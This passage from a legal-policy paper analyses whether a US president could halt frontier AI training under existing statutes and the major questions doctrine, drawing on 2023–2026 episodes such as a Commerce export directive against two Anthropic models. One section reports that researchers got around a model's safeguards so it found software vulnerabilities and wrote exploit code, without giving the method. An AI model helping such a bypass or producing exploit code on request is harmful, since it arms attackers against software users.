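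Critics thought that even a reporting duty exceeded the Act. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that the power to demand reports exists only to serve the Act's other purposes, which concern the supply of goods and services for national defense. Presidents have used the Act to expand mining, speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and Biden's order cited concerns such as discrimination and fraud, which have no clear link to defense. Mehra's argument is stronger against these wider aims than against the reporting section, which referred to national defense and critical infrastructure.

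Mehra also thought a court might find the reporting duty to be a major question, citing the cost of preparing detailed disclosures and the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024. Such a ruling would stretch the doctrine a long way, since the order left companies free to train whatever they liked. President Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on its use of the Act.

The government could still cite the order to show that the Act covers AI developers at all. Rozenshtein accepts that point but warns that it does not make every demand on them lawful. Mehra objected that compute thresholds and disclosure duties slowed American AI development and so got the "means-end connection exactly backward". Her objection would be stronger against a halt, because a halt would slow development on purpose.

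### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to model weights. It required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule also capped sales of advanced chips to many countries.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The administration also adopted a policy of not enforcing it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

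The controls on weights applied to what a developer did with a model after training it. The chip caps came closer to limiting training, because a foreign developer without enough chips cannot complete a large run. But they restricted sales abroad, which export law ordinarily covers. Neither part of the rule would have stopped an American company from training a model in an American data center.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

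On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The company was refusing to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. Title I lets the president compel companies to accept contracts, in addition to granting the priorities and allocation powers. Officials use the priorities power regularly. The government used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers, but has hardly used it since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites.

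Korean War metal rationing is probably the best historical precedent for a halt under the Act, because it limited what civilian factories could make. But the government withheld metal from those factories so that military suppliers could have it. A training halt would supply nothing to the military unless officials also redirected the idle chips. Without that step, a court could see the order as a ban presented as an allocation.

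If the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic retrain Claude without safety limits, it was asking for a product the company did not make. Baker argued that if Congress had meant to allow this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Rozenshtein thought the major questions doctrine supported the same conclusion, and that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. A halt to training would be very far from priority access, because the government would not be ordering any product.

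The threat did not lead to a court ruling on the Act. Fortune (2026) reported that the Defense Department instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after contract talks broke down. Rozenshtein had noted that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. The executive can use such threats to influence AI companies without creating a precedent that judges would respect.

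The Act also has to be in force. Most of its powers expired on September 30, 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived them in November, but only until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). CRS reported in an update that Congress extended them in December 2025 to September 30, 2026. A bill pending in August, H.R. 7688, would have added five years, according to CRS.

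Without a further extension, a president could not use the Act's priorities and allocation powers after September, although a few other sections have no expiry date. The two extensions in late 2025 would also give the government little support. When Congress renews a statute unchanged, courts sometimes infer that it approves of how officials have read the statute, but Trump had revoked the order that applied the Act to AI training before those extensions.

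### The voluntary framework of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". In May, Trump had canceled a signing ceremony for an earlier version about three hours before it was due to start. He said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

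A leaked draft of the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. According to S&P Global (2026), the June order directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

A voluntary framework does not remove any power Congress has granted, and the draft disclaimer applied only to its own section of the order. A later president could still rely on export law or the Defense Production Act. But a court looking for signs that the executive had claimed control over AI development would find that the White House was avoiding such a claim in early June 2026.

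### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyberdefense. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

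On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a license to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Commerce cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

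Access ended for everyone because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while testing the models.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It warned that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

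On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions in a second letter, which allowed a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the license requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners.

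Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, computing power for testing and faster warnings about misuse.

The department did not give up its claim to the power. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was describing what could happen to developers that did not follow the voluntary process in the June 2 order. His statement makes the process look less voluntary, although it refers to distributing models, not training them.

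### Doubts about the directive's legal basis

Most of the legal doubt concerns whether using a model remotely counts as an export. When someone in Canada sends a prompt to Fable 5, the weights stay on servers in the United States and only an answer crosses the border. For a foreign national already in the United States, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic "released" controlled technology to that person.

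The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it probably did not. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. Its rules on foreign nationals inside the country also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. The essay argues that the treatment of object code weakens that reply, and concludes that the directive's legal basis "appears novel and uncertain".

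Commerce's past advice also causes difficulty. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the department's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Its supporters presumably thought existing law did not go that far.

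Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and found its legal framework at least plausible on its face. He thought the model's weights fitted export law best, though controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not ordinary users. He also saw an argument for controlling some of the model's answers, because export law covers information needed to develop or use restricted items such as tools for cyberattacks. But that argument would justify a complete ban on foreign access only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

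The two cited provisions also fit the order poorly. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026)). Kessler later said "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as license applications.

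Treasury's sanctions are a better precedent for controlling remote services, since those on Russia already cover some cloud services. But they rest on IEEPA, which exempts informational materials, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, IEEPA is an even weaker legal basis than export law.

These doubts come from the ordinary meaning of the export rules and do not depend on the major questions doctrine. They would be more serious for a training halt. If remote access to a finished model is barely an export, a training run in an American data center is even harder to describe as one, because it has no foreign user and sends no answers abroad.

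Export controls could most plausibly affect training through a company's foreign employees. Many AI researchers are not US citizens or permanent residents, and Commerce could require a license before they handled the weights of a model in training. That might slow a training run considerably, but it would not stop one, because the company could continue with staff the restriction did not cover.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

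Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the directive in federal court in Washington on June 23. The company was an Anthropic customer that relied on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It said the shutdown had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement.

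MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets rules for how agencies make decisions. Legion also argued that the models fell within the exemption for informational materials. Neither MLex's nor Mayer Brown's summary of the suit mentions the major questions doctrine. Legion needed the doctrine less than a challenger to a training halt would, because it could argue from the statutory text that no export had taken place.

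Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court no longer needed to do most of what the company had asked. Judges usually dismiss a case once nothing is left to decide, but they can continue if the government could easily repeat its conduct. Kessler's remark about the tools at his disposal would help Legion argue that Commerce could.

The suit also shows that a customer might challenge a halt when the developer does not. Anthropic complied with the directive and was not a party to Legion's case. Legion had a contract to use an existing product and lost access overnight. But a customer waiting for an unfinished model would find it harder to prove a concrete injury.

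### How far the precedents reach

| Measure | Legal basis | What it required | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Reports on large training runs | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Export Control Reform Act | Licenses to export some weights and chips | Rescission announced in May 2025 |
| Pentagon threat (February 2026) | Defense Production Act, probably Title I | Claude on the Pentagon's terms | Pentagon turned to a supply-chain designation |
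| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary framework | Nothing; developers may share models before release | Commerce cited it as current policy in July |
| Directive to Anthropic (June 12, 2026) | Export Control Reform Act | A license before foreign nationals could use two models | Withdrawn on June 30 |

The June directive is the government's best precedent. Commerce wrote to a single developer, Anthropic, without warning, and two leading models went off the market the same day. This closely resembles the single-company halt in form. But Commerce never claimed that it could stop Americans from using the models. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Anthropic also remained free to train new models, although its foreign staff could not work with the two restricted models.

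Commerce has also sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government could present a halt as another such restriction, but the Supreme Court's treatment of the mercury rule favors the challengers. The majority looked closely at how that earlier rule worked and did not accept a general resemblance as enough.

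Officials could fairly answer that for most of these statutes' history there was no frontier training to halt. Tariffs were familiar when Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, so later presidents' failure to impose them under that law suggested that it did not authorize them. Nobody was training frontier models then, or in 1950 when Congress passed the Defense Production Act, so decades of inaction prove little about AI. The government would find the years since 2023 harder to explain, because the Biden and Trump administrations both considered the risks of frontier models but chose reporting duties and voluntary testing, respectively, without claiming the power to stop a training run.

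A single contested use is also weak support for a larger claim. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Congress has accepted Commerce's rule on releasing technology to foreign nationals inside the country by leaving it in place. The June directive has no comparable history. It lasted 18 days, members of both parties questioned it, and Commerce withdrew it soon after the first lawsuit. Relying on it could backfire, since challengers could quote the many lawyers who called it novel or unprecedented at the time.

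Challengers could also argue that the executive has contradicted itself. In *Brown & Williamson*, the FDA's long insistence that it had no power over cigarettes counted heavily against its later claim that it did. Commerce's three opinions on cloud software are similar, but they don't address training. They would help challengers against a halt that depended on remote access, but much less against one based on the Defense Production Act.

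A halt would fit Commerce's usual work better than the rule in *West Virginia* fit the EPA's. Commerce includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models under agreements with developers, and Kessler pointed to that center when lawmakers asked who had assessed the risk from Anthropic's models. The center's expertise would help Commerce defend a review of one dangerous run. It would help less with the general halt, because testing models is different from deciding how fast an industry may advance. An order under the Defense Production Act would fit worst, because the government usually uses the Act to increase production.

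## Whether a narrow halt above a compute threshold escapes the doctrine

A president could try to avoid the major questions doctrine by halting only training runs above a very high compute threshold, under an order that expired within months. Under current statutes, the government would probably fail to persuade a court that such an order is too small to raise a major question, because the Supreme Court has considered how much power the government was claiming, not just the size of the order. When the Court has upheld a narrow measure, Congress had usually set the limit that made it narrow.

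### The argument for escape

The government's argument for the threshold halt has five premises:

1. Only a few developers could exceed the threshold, and each would have at most one or two runs that did.
2. The halt ends after 90 days.
3. Existing models stay in use, and developers can keep training new ones at today's scale.
4. The order therefore costs little and affects few people.
5. Courts judge significance by the effects of the order in front of them.

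If all five are true, the question is not major, and a court would interpret the statute in the ordinary way.

The second and third premises come from the wording of the order, although the president could renew it. The fourth is plausible, since the estimated direct cost ranges from nothing to $15 billion. The delay would also be fairly modest. According to Epoch AI, the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or roughly 50% in 90 days. But a frontier run takes about 100 days, so a developer that had to wait could lose almost the length of a full run.

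The fifth premise matters most because, if courts also consider everything else the government's reading of the statute would allow, an order may fall under the major questions doctrine even if its own effects are small.

### How many models exceed each threshold

The first premise depends on where the government sets the threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that might have reached that level. Twelve developers, seven of them American, made the 33 models. Only two models had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

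Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts rapid growth in the number of "notable" models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Notable models are those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important. The median forecast was 10 such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. The first models above 10^27 would arrive about a year after the first above 10^26.

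| Threshold | Models identified by mid-2025 | Forecast for the start of 2027 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 33, from 12 developers | Not given | Not given |
| 10^26 operations | 2, from 2 developers | About 30 (range 10–80) | Over 200 (range 60–500) |
| 10^27 operations | None with an estimate that high | Not given | Over 100 |

The general halt uses a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, so its coverage would grow from a few models to hundreds by 2030 if these trends continued. The threshold halt would cover far fewer because its threshold is just above the largest run so far. In a typical past year, only three notable models used more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run. Epoch AI expects that number to reach 11 by 2030 in its median scenario.

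Officials would also need to know the size of the largest completed run, which developers often keep secret. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative published *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a request for predictions about the first 10^27 run, the largest publicly known model was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Some models released in 2026 have probably passed 10^27, but their developers have not published the figures. A threshold based on the public estimate for Grok 4 could therefore stop runs no larger than ones already completed.

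Outside estimates are too rough to solve this problem. For models whose developers disclose little, Epoch AI infers training computation from test scores, and when it checked such estimates, they differed from the true figure by an average factor of 2.2. The government would therefore have to get the figures from the developers before it could write a narrow order.

### The eviction ban

The Supreme Court considered a short and partly limited eviction order in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). In March 2020 Congress imposed a 120-day ban on evictions from properties with certain kinds of federal support. After that ban expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned evictions from all residential properties nationwide and extended its ban several times.

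The CDC's ban lapsed on July 31, 2021. Three days later the agency issued a new one, which applied only in counties with substantial or high levels of COVID-19 and was set to run until October 3. That is about two months, shorter than the threshold halt's 90 days.

The agency relied on a 1944 law that lets it make regulations it judges "necessary" to stop disease from spreading between states. The law's next sentence gives examples, such as fumigation and pest extermination. The justices thought these examples showed the kind of measure Congress had in mind, and they found a ban on evictions too far removed from them. They added that even if the text were ambiguous, the "sheer scope" of the claimed authority would count against the government.

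To show that scope, the Supreme Court first looked at the reach of the order itself. The ban covered at least 80% of the country, including 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The justices also used the nearly $50 billion Congress had provided in emergency rental assistance as a rough measure of the ban's economic impact.

They then asked whether the government's reading would also let the CDC require free grocery delivery to the sick, free computers for people working from home, or free high-speed internet. The government had identified no limit in the statute except that the CDC must consider a measure necessary. A judge could similarly ask a government lawyer whether the power to stop training runs above 10^27 operations for 90 days would also let the president stop runs above 10^25 for five years.

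Limiting its new ban to certain counties did not help the CDC. The majority said that apart from "slightly narrowing the geographic scope", the new ban was indistinguishable from the old one. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought it was much more carefully tailored. He pointed out that fewer than 20% of counties would have met its criteria in June. By late August, over 90% did, because infections had risen while the criteria stayed the same. A fixed compute threshold has the same weakness, since it would cover more training runs as developers use more compute.

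The ban's short duration did help the government temporarily. In June 2021, when the landlords first asked the Court to end the earlier ban, Justice Kavanaugh thought it was unlawful but voted to leave it in force because it would expire within a few weeks and states could use the time to distribute rental aid. A first 90-day halt might similarly expire before the courts stopped it. Courts would probably be less patient if the government renewed the order, as the CDC found when it reimposed the ban.

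*Alabama Realtors* does not settle whether a small order can raise a major question because the legal theory behind it is broad. The eviction ban and the theory supporting it were both enormous in scope, so the justices did not have to decide which one mattered.

### The EPA's own threshold

The better test is the Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), in which the EPA chose a threshold to make its reading of a statute manageable. Under the Clean Air Act, factories and other facilities need permits if they could emit 100 or 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", depending on the program and the type of facility. The EPA read this phrase to include greenhouse gases.

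Facilities emit greenhouse gases in far larger quantities than ordinary pollutants, so applying the statute's thresholds to those gases would have required far more facilities to get permits. The EPA calculated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. The number of facilities needing operating permits would grow from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million, and the newly covered ones would spend $147 billion on permitting.

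To avoid this, the EPA set its own threshold of 100,000 tons a year for greenhouse gases. It said it might lower the figure later and promised to reconsider small facilities by 2016.

The Supreme Court rejected the approach. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency cannot replace clear numbers in a statute with numbers it prefers. He also objected that the EPA was claiming authority over millions of small facilities and would decide "on an ongoing basis" how many of them to regulate. In the same part of the opinion, he relied on the major questions doctrine without naming it.

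*Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* is the strongest evidence that the power an agency claims can matter more than the order it issues. According to the government, the additional facilities covered by the EPA's threshold and its next planned step produced only 3% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources. The Supreme Court still took into account the tens of thousands of construction projects and millions of facilities that the EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act would cover without the threshold.

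The government could point to two differences from the EPA case. First, the EPA had rewritten numbers in the statute, but the laws a president might use for a training halt contain no such numbers. Second, the EPA had conceded that its reading would make the permit programs "unrecognizable" to the Congress that designed them, which Scalia called a "singular situation". A government lawyer defending a training halt would not concede this, so judges would have to work out how far the government's reading extended.

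The EPA won the other half of the case, with the support of seven justices. Some large facilities, which the Court called "anyway" sources, already needed construction permits because of their ordinary pollution. The Court allowed the EPA to require these facilities to use the best available technology to control greenhouse gases too. Scalia reasoned that this only moderately increased what the agency could demand of facilities it already regulated.

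The Court upheld the requirement for these facilities, which produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, and struck down the one that covered only another 3%. Scalia said from the bench that the EPA was "getting almost everything it wanted" (quoted in Leiter 2015, *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*). The surviving requirement had large effects but rested on a narrow claim of power.

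The justices also did not object in general to agencies choosing thresholds. They said the EPA could exempt facilities with trivial greenhouse gas emissions if it justified the cutoff properly. By that reasoning, officials could use a compute threshold to decide which training runs to stop if Congress had given the president power to stop them, but a threshold could not substitute for that missing power.

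### The vaccine mandate for health workers

The Supreme Court's *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) shows that the government can win with a new measure that stays within an existing program. The health secretary required facilities that receive money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programs, to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. The rule exempted staff with medical or religious reasons and those who worked remotely full-time.

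The justices allowed the rule 5–4 on January 13, 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Biden v. Missouri*, and blocked the workplace vaccination-or-testing mandate the same day. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The workplace mandate also had a size threshold. It applied only to employers with at least 100 employees, a number the agency had chosen, and still covered 84 million people.

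Congress had let the health secretary set funding conditions that he considered "necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients. The CDC's statute also used the word "necessary," and the justices found it far too weak a limit there. The secretary's statute differed because it confined his power to patient safety at facilities that took federal money.

The majority in *Biden v. Missouri* called vaccination a "straightforward and predictable example" of the regulations Congress had authorized, as quoted in George Washington University's *Biden v. Missouri; Becerra v. Louisiana*. It also said that the pandemic's unprecedented circumstances were no reason to limit powers the health department "has long been recognized to have", as JD Supra reports. A new problem can therefore justify using an established power in a new way, but the government would still need an established power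 to rely on.

Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett dissented. They thought the government had not shown that Congress gave the agency "that broad authority", according to the American Health Law Association's *Supreme Court Allows Health Care Worker Vaccine*. All four are still on the Court, so if they took the same view of a training halt, the government would need all five other votes. Its position would also be weaker than in 2022 because it has no comparable program that sets conditions on AI training.

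The nearest equivalent for AI would be a condition in federal contracts. The government might refuse to buy models from any developer that trained above a set threshold. Such a condition would still need a basis in federal purchasing law. A developer could also avoid it by giving up government business, so it would put pressure on developers but would not be a halt.

### Who set the limit

In these cases, the government did better when Congress had set the limit it relied on.

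| Measure | Limit | Who set the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction ban (2021) | Counties with substantial or high COVID-19 levels | CDC | Blocked |
| Workplace vaccination or testing (2022) | Employers with at least 100 employees | Workplace-safety agency | Blocked |
| Greenhouse gas permits for new facilities (2014) | 100,000 tons a year | EPA | Struck down |
| Greenhouse gas controls at "anyway" sources (2014) | Facilities that already needed a permit | Congress | Upheld |
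| Vaccination of health workers (2022) | Facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money | Congress | Upheld |

This pattern fits the doctrine's purpose. A limit in the statute is evidence that Congress considered how far the power should extend and chose to stop there. But a later official can remove a limit that the agency chose itself. A court that considered only the current limit would let an agency establish a sweeping power through a modest first order and then expand it.

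But five results are not many, and the two successful measures shared both a statutory limit and a history of regulation of the facilities they covered, so it is hard to tell how much the limit contributed. A statutory limit does not guarantee success either. The government lost in *West Virginia* even though the power-plant rule applied to an industry that the EPA had long regulated.

There is also a good objection to judging an order by its most extreme implications. Congress often grants broad powers on purpose, and a lawyer can imagine an alarming use for almost any of them. Breyer noted in the eviction case that the CDC could impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a ban on evictions does. If courts took every hypothetical seriously, few general statutes would support a new measure. *Biden v. Missouri* suggests most justices don't do this, since the health secretary's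 authority could also support many rules that nobody had yet proposed.

Courts therefore seem to weigh both the order itself and the power the government claims. They usually cite figures about the order, but when they worry about where the government would stop, they are considering the power it claims. So the fifth premise of the argument that a narrow halt escapes the doctrine is at best half true.

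### Whether any statute has a matching limit

None of the three statutes that a president might use distinguishes training runs by size. Each has limits, but they concern other things.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the military could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting that market. This requirement could limit an order redirecting AI chips to the military, but it would provide no basis for halting a training run of 1.1 × 10^27 operations while allowing one of 9 × 10^26. IEEPA and the Export Control Reform Act depend on foreign links, which a small run for a foreign customer might have and a huge domestic run might lack.

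Export control offers a precedent for a computing threshold. In the 1990s, US rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

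The government could cite this history to show that officials may set and adjust a computing threshold under a general statute. But the supercomputer threshold worked like the EPA's cutoff for trivial emissions. Congress had given the executive power over exports, and the threshold determined which exports needed a license. Nothing in that history suggests that officials could have stopped an American company from building a supercomputer for its own use.

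Congress and state legislatures have written more suitable limits when they wanted them. The federal Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to get EPA clearance before making a new chemical, and the agency keeps a list of existing chemicals to determine which are new. A threshold halt similarly permits what developers have already done and stops them from going further. Challengers could argue that Congress knows how to restrict new activities and has not done so for AI.

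California nearly enacted a statutory limit for large training runs in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. Its final version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. A federal law with this structure would let officials adjust the compute threshold but not extend the rule to models below the cost threshold.

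Even a statute written for AI might not prevent every major questions challenge. The Institute for Law & AI imagines a licensing law that requires the Commerce Department to define frontier models and update the definition regularly. If the department used a compute threshold for ten years and then switched to a test of capabilities, a skeptical court might treat the change as a major question. An order based on a much older law that doesn't mention AI models would be far more vulnerable to such a challenge.

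Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies could not require approval for AI development until Congress passed new legislation, because of the major questions doctrine and other rules of administrative law. Existing laws set no limit on the size of training runs, which supports the same conclusion for a halt above a compute threshold.

The administration's own policy would not fill the gap. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the administration had not published its framework for frontier models as of October 2026, so it was unclear which models were covered. Even if the framework contained a precise threshold, the executive would have written it and could change it.

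### Problems with the threshold itself

Officials would have good reasons to lower a threshold after setting it. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for an equally capable model by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. For a model that takes 10^27 operations today, the requirement a year later would be:

10^27 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 5.6 × 10^26 operations, with slow progress

10^27 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 operations, with fast progress

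Over 90 days, the compute needed to train an equally capable model would fall by 13–34%, so a single halt with a fixed threshold would miss few of the models it was meant to stop. If the president kept renewing the halt, officials would have to lower the threshold by 44–81% within a year to keep stopping equally capable models. By then the order could cover training runs smaller than ones companies had completed before it began, and it would look increasingly like the general halt.

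Developers could also stay below the threshold by stopping a run just short of it, releasing the model, and improving it later with a separate round of training. SB 1047 dealt with this by also covering models made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A president could add a similar rule to a halt, but the order would then restrict improvements to existing models as well as the largest new runs.

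These problems help challengers show that the initial threshold is a poor guide to how far the government will go. The president could reduce the risk by promising in the order that the threshold would only ever rise and that the halt would end after 90 days unless renewed. Such promises would help politically and might reassure some judges. But the president could revoke them with another order, so they would not limit the asserted power as a statute would.

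The number of developers above the threshold is also a poor guide to economic importance. OpenAI alone used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An order that bound only OpenAI and two or three competitors would affect companies at the center of the industry, even if it exempted thousands of smaller ones.

This concentration can also help the government. In *Utility Air*, the justices thought Congress had designed the permit programs for "a relative handful of large sources capable of shouldering heavy" burdens, and they objected to extending them to shops, schools and churches. The eviction ban likewise put costs on many landlords of modest means. Frontier developers have large budgets and legal departments, so an order limited to them would avoid that concern. The government would still face the objection that Congress never set up a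 program to control their AI training.

### Scoring the three orders

The table rates how strongly each factor suggests that an order raises a major question, assuming the government relies on one of the three existing statutes.

| Factor | General halt | Threshold halt | Single-company halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic weight | Strong: $7 billion to about $100 billion in direct costs in the first year, plus canceled investment | Weak to moderate: possibly no direct cost, at most about $15 billion | Weak: $35 million to $7 billion, almost all of it falling on one developer |
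| Political weight | Strong: slowing AI is a national debate, and even prominent advocates of caution oppose a general pause | Moderate: many people support a slowdown, but proposals for short delays have drawn sharp criticism | Weak to moderate: a bill with sponsors from both parties would allow similar orders |
| Novelty | Strong: no president has stopped domestic training | Strong: existing thresholds trigger disclosure or safety duties, not a halt | Moderate: the June 2026 directive had a similar form but restricted access to finished models |
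| Poor fit with the statute | Strong: no provision covers the pace of AI development | Strong: no provision distinguishes runs by size | Moderate: reviewing one run is closer to export licensing, but the government still needs a link to exports |
| Asserted power | Strong: the order itself covers the whole frontier | Strong: the same reading would allow a lower threshold and a longer halt | Weak or strong: it depends on why the government says it may stop this run |

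The general halt rates strongly on every factor, so it would probably be major however a court combined them. The threshold halt is harder to classify because its ratings conflict. If a court adopted the Constitutional Accountability Center's two requirements, the government could argue that a halt costing $100 million was too small to be major. That argument would be strongest if no developer had planned a run above the threshold.

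*Utility Air* is the main obstacle to a narrow halt escaping the doctrine. Without the threshold, the government's reading would allow a halt on every large training run in the country, which would cost at least as much as the general halt. If a judge considers that broader power, the economic rating changes from weak to strong. Challengers would therefore be more likely to win than the government, although a judge who measured only immediate effects could reasonably disagree. The crypto rulings would not help the government much because they concerned disclosure.

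A single-company halt could rest on a much smaller claim of power, depending on the legal theory. If the Commerce Department claimed it could stop any run it considered dangerous, only its own judgment would limit that power, as was true for the CDC, and the order's small size would offer little protection from the doctrine. The department would have a stronger case if it relied on a fact that the statute makes relevant.

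For example, if a foreign company rented an American data center for a training run, the run would have the foreign interest IEEPA requires. Under the Defense Production Act, officials might take particular chips they needed for a military project, which could delay the run a developer had reserved them for. Either theory would exclude most training runs by its own terms, so a judge would have less reason to fear that the government was reading a power over the whole industry into the statute. The government would still have to meet the statute's other conditions, and neither theory would let it stop an American company's run just because the resulting model might be dangerous.

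## Whether an emergency or national-security purpose changes the answer

A president would almost certainly defend a halt as a response to an emergency or a threat to national security. Declaring an emergency would probably not stop a court from applying the major questions doctrine. A national-security purpose might, because the justices disagree about whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs. But an order that stops American companies from using American data centers looks domestic, and the government would have to show that it concerns foreign affairs.

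### The two exceptions the government sought

In *Learning Resources*, the government asked the Supreme Court to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine. It argued that courts should not demand precise wording in these laws because Congress passes them to let the president respond to dangers nobody has listed in advance. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the plurality, replied that the government had already lost with nearly the same argument in *Nebraska*, where the Education Department relied on a law for national emergencies.

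He also said to be especially careful with emergency laws because, as Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a 1952 case, emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of emergencies that presidents declared under IEEPA are still in force. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis, more than four decades ago.

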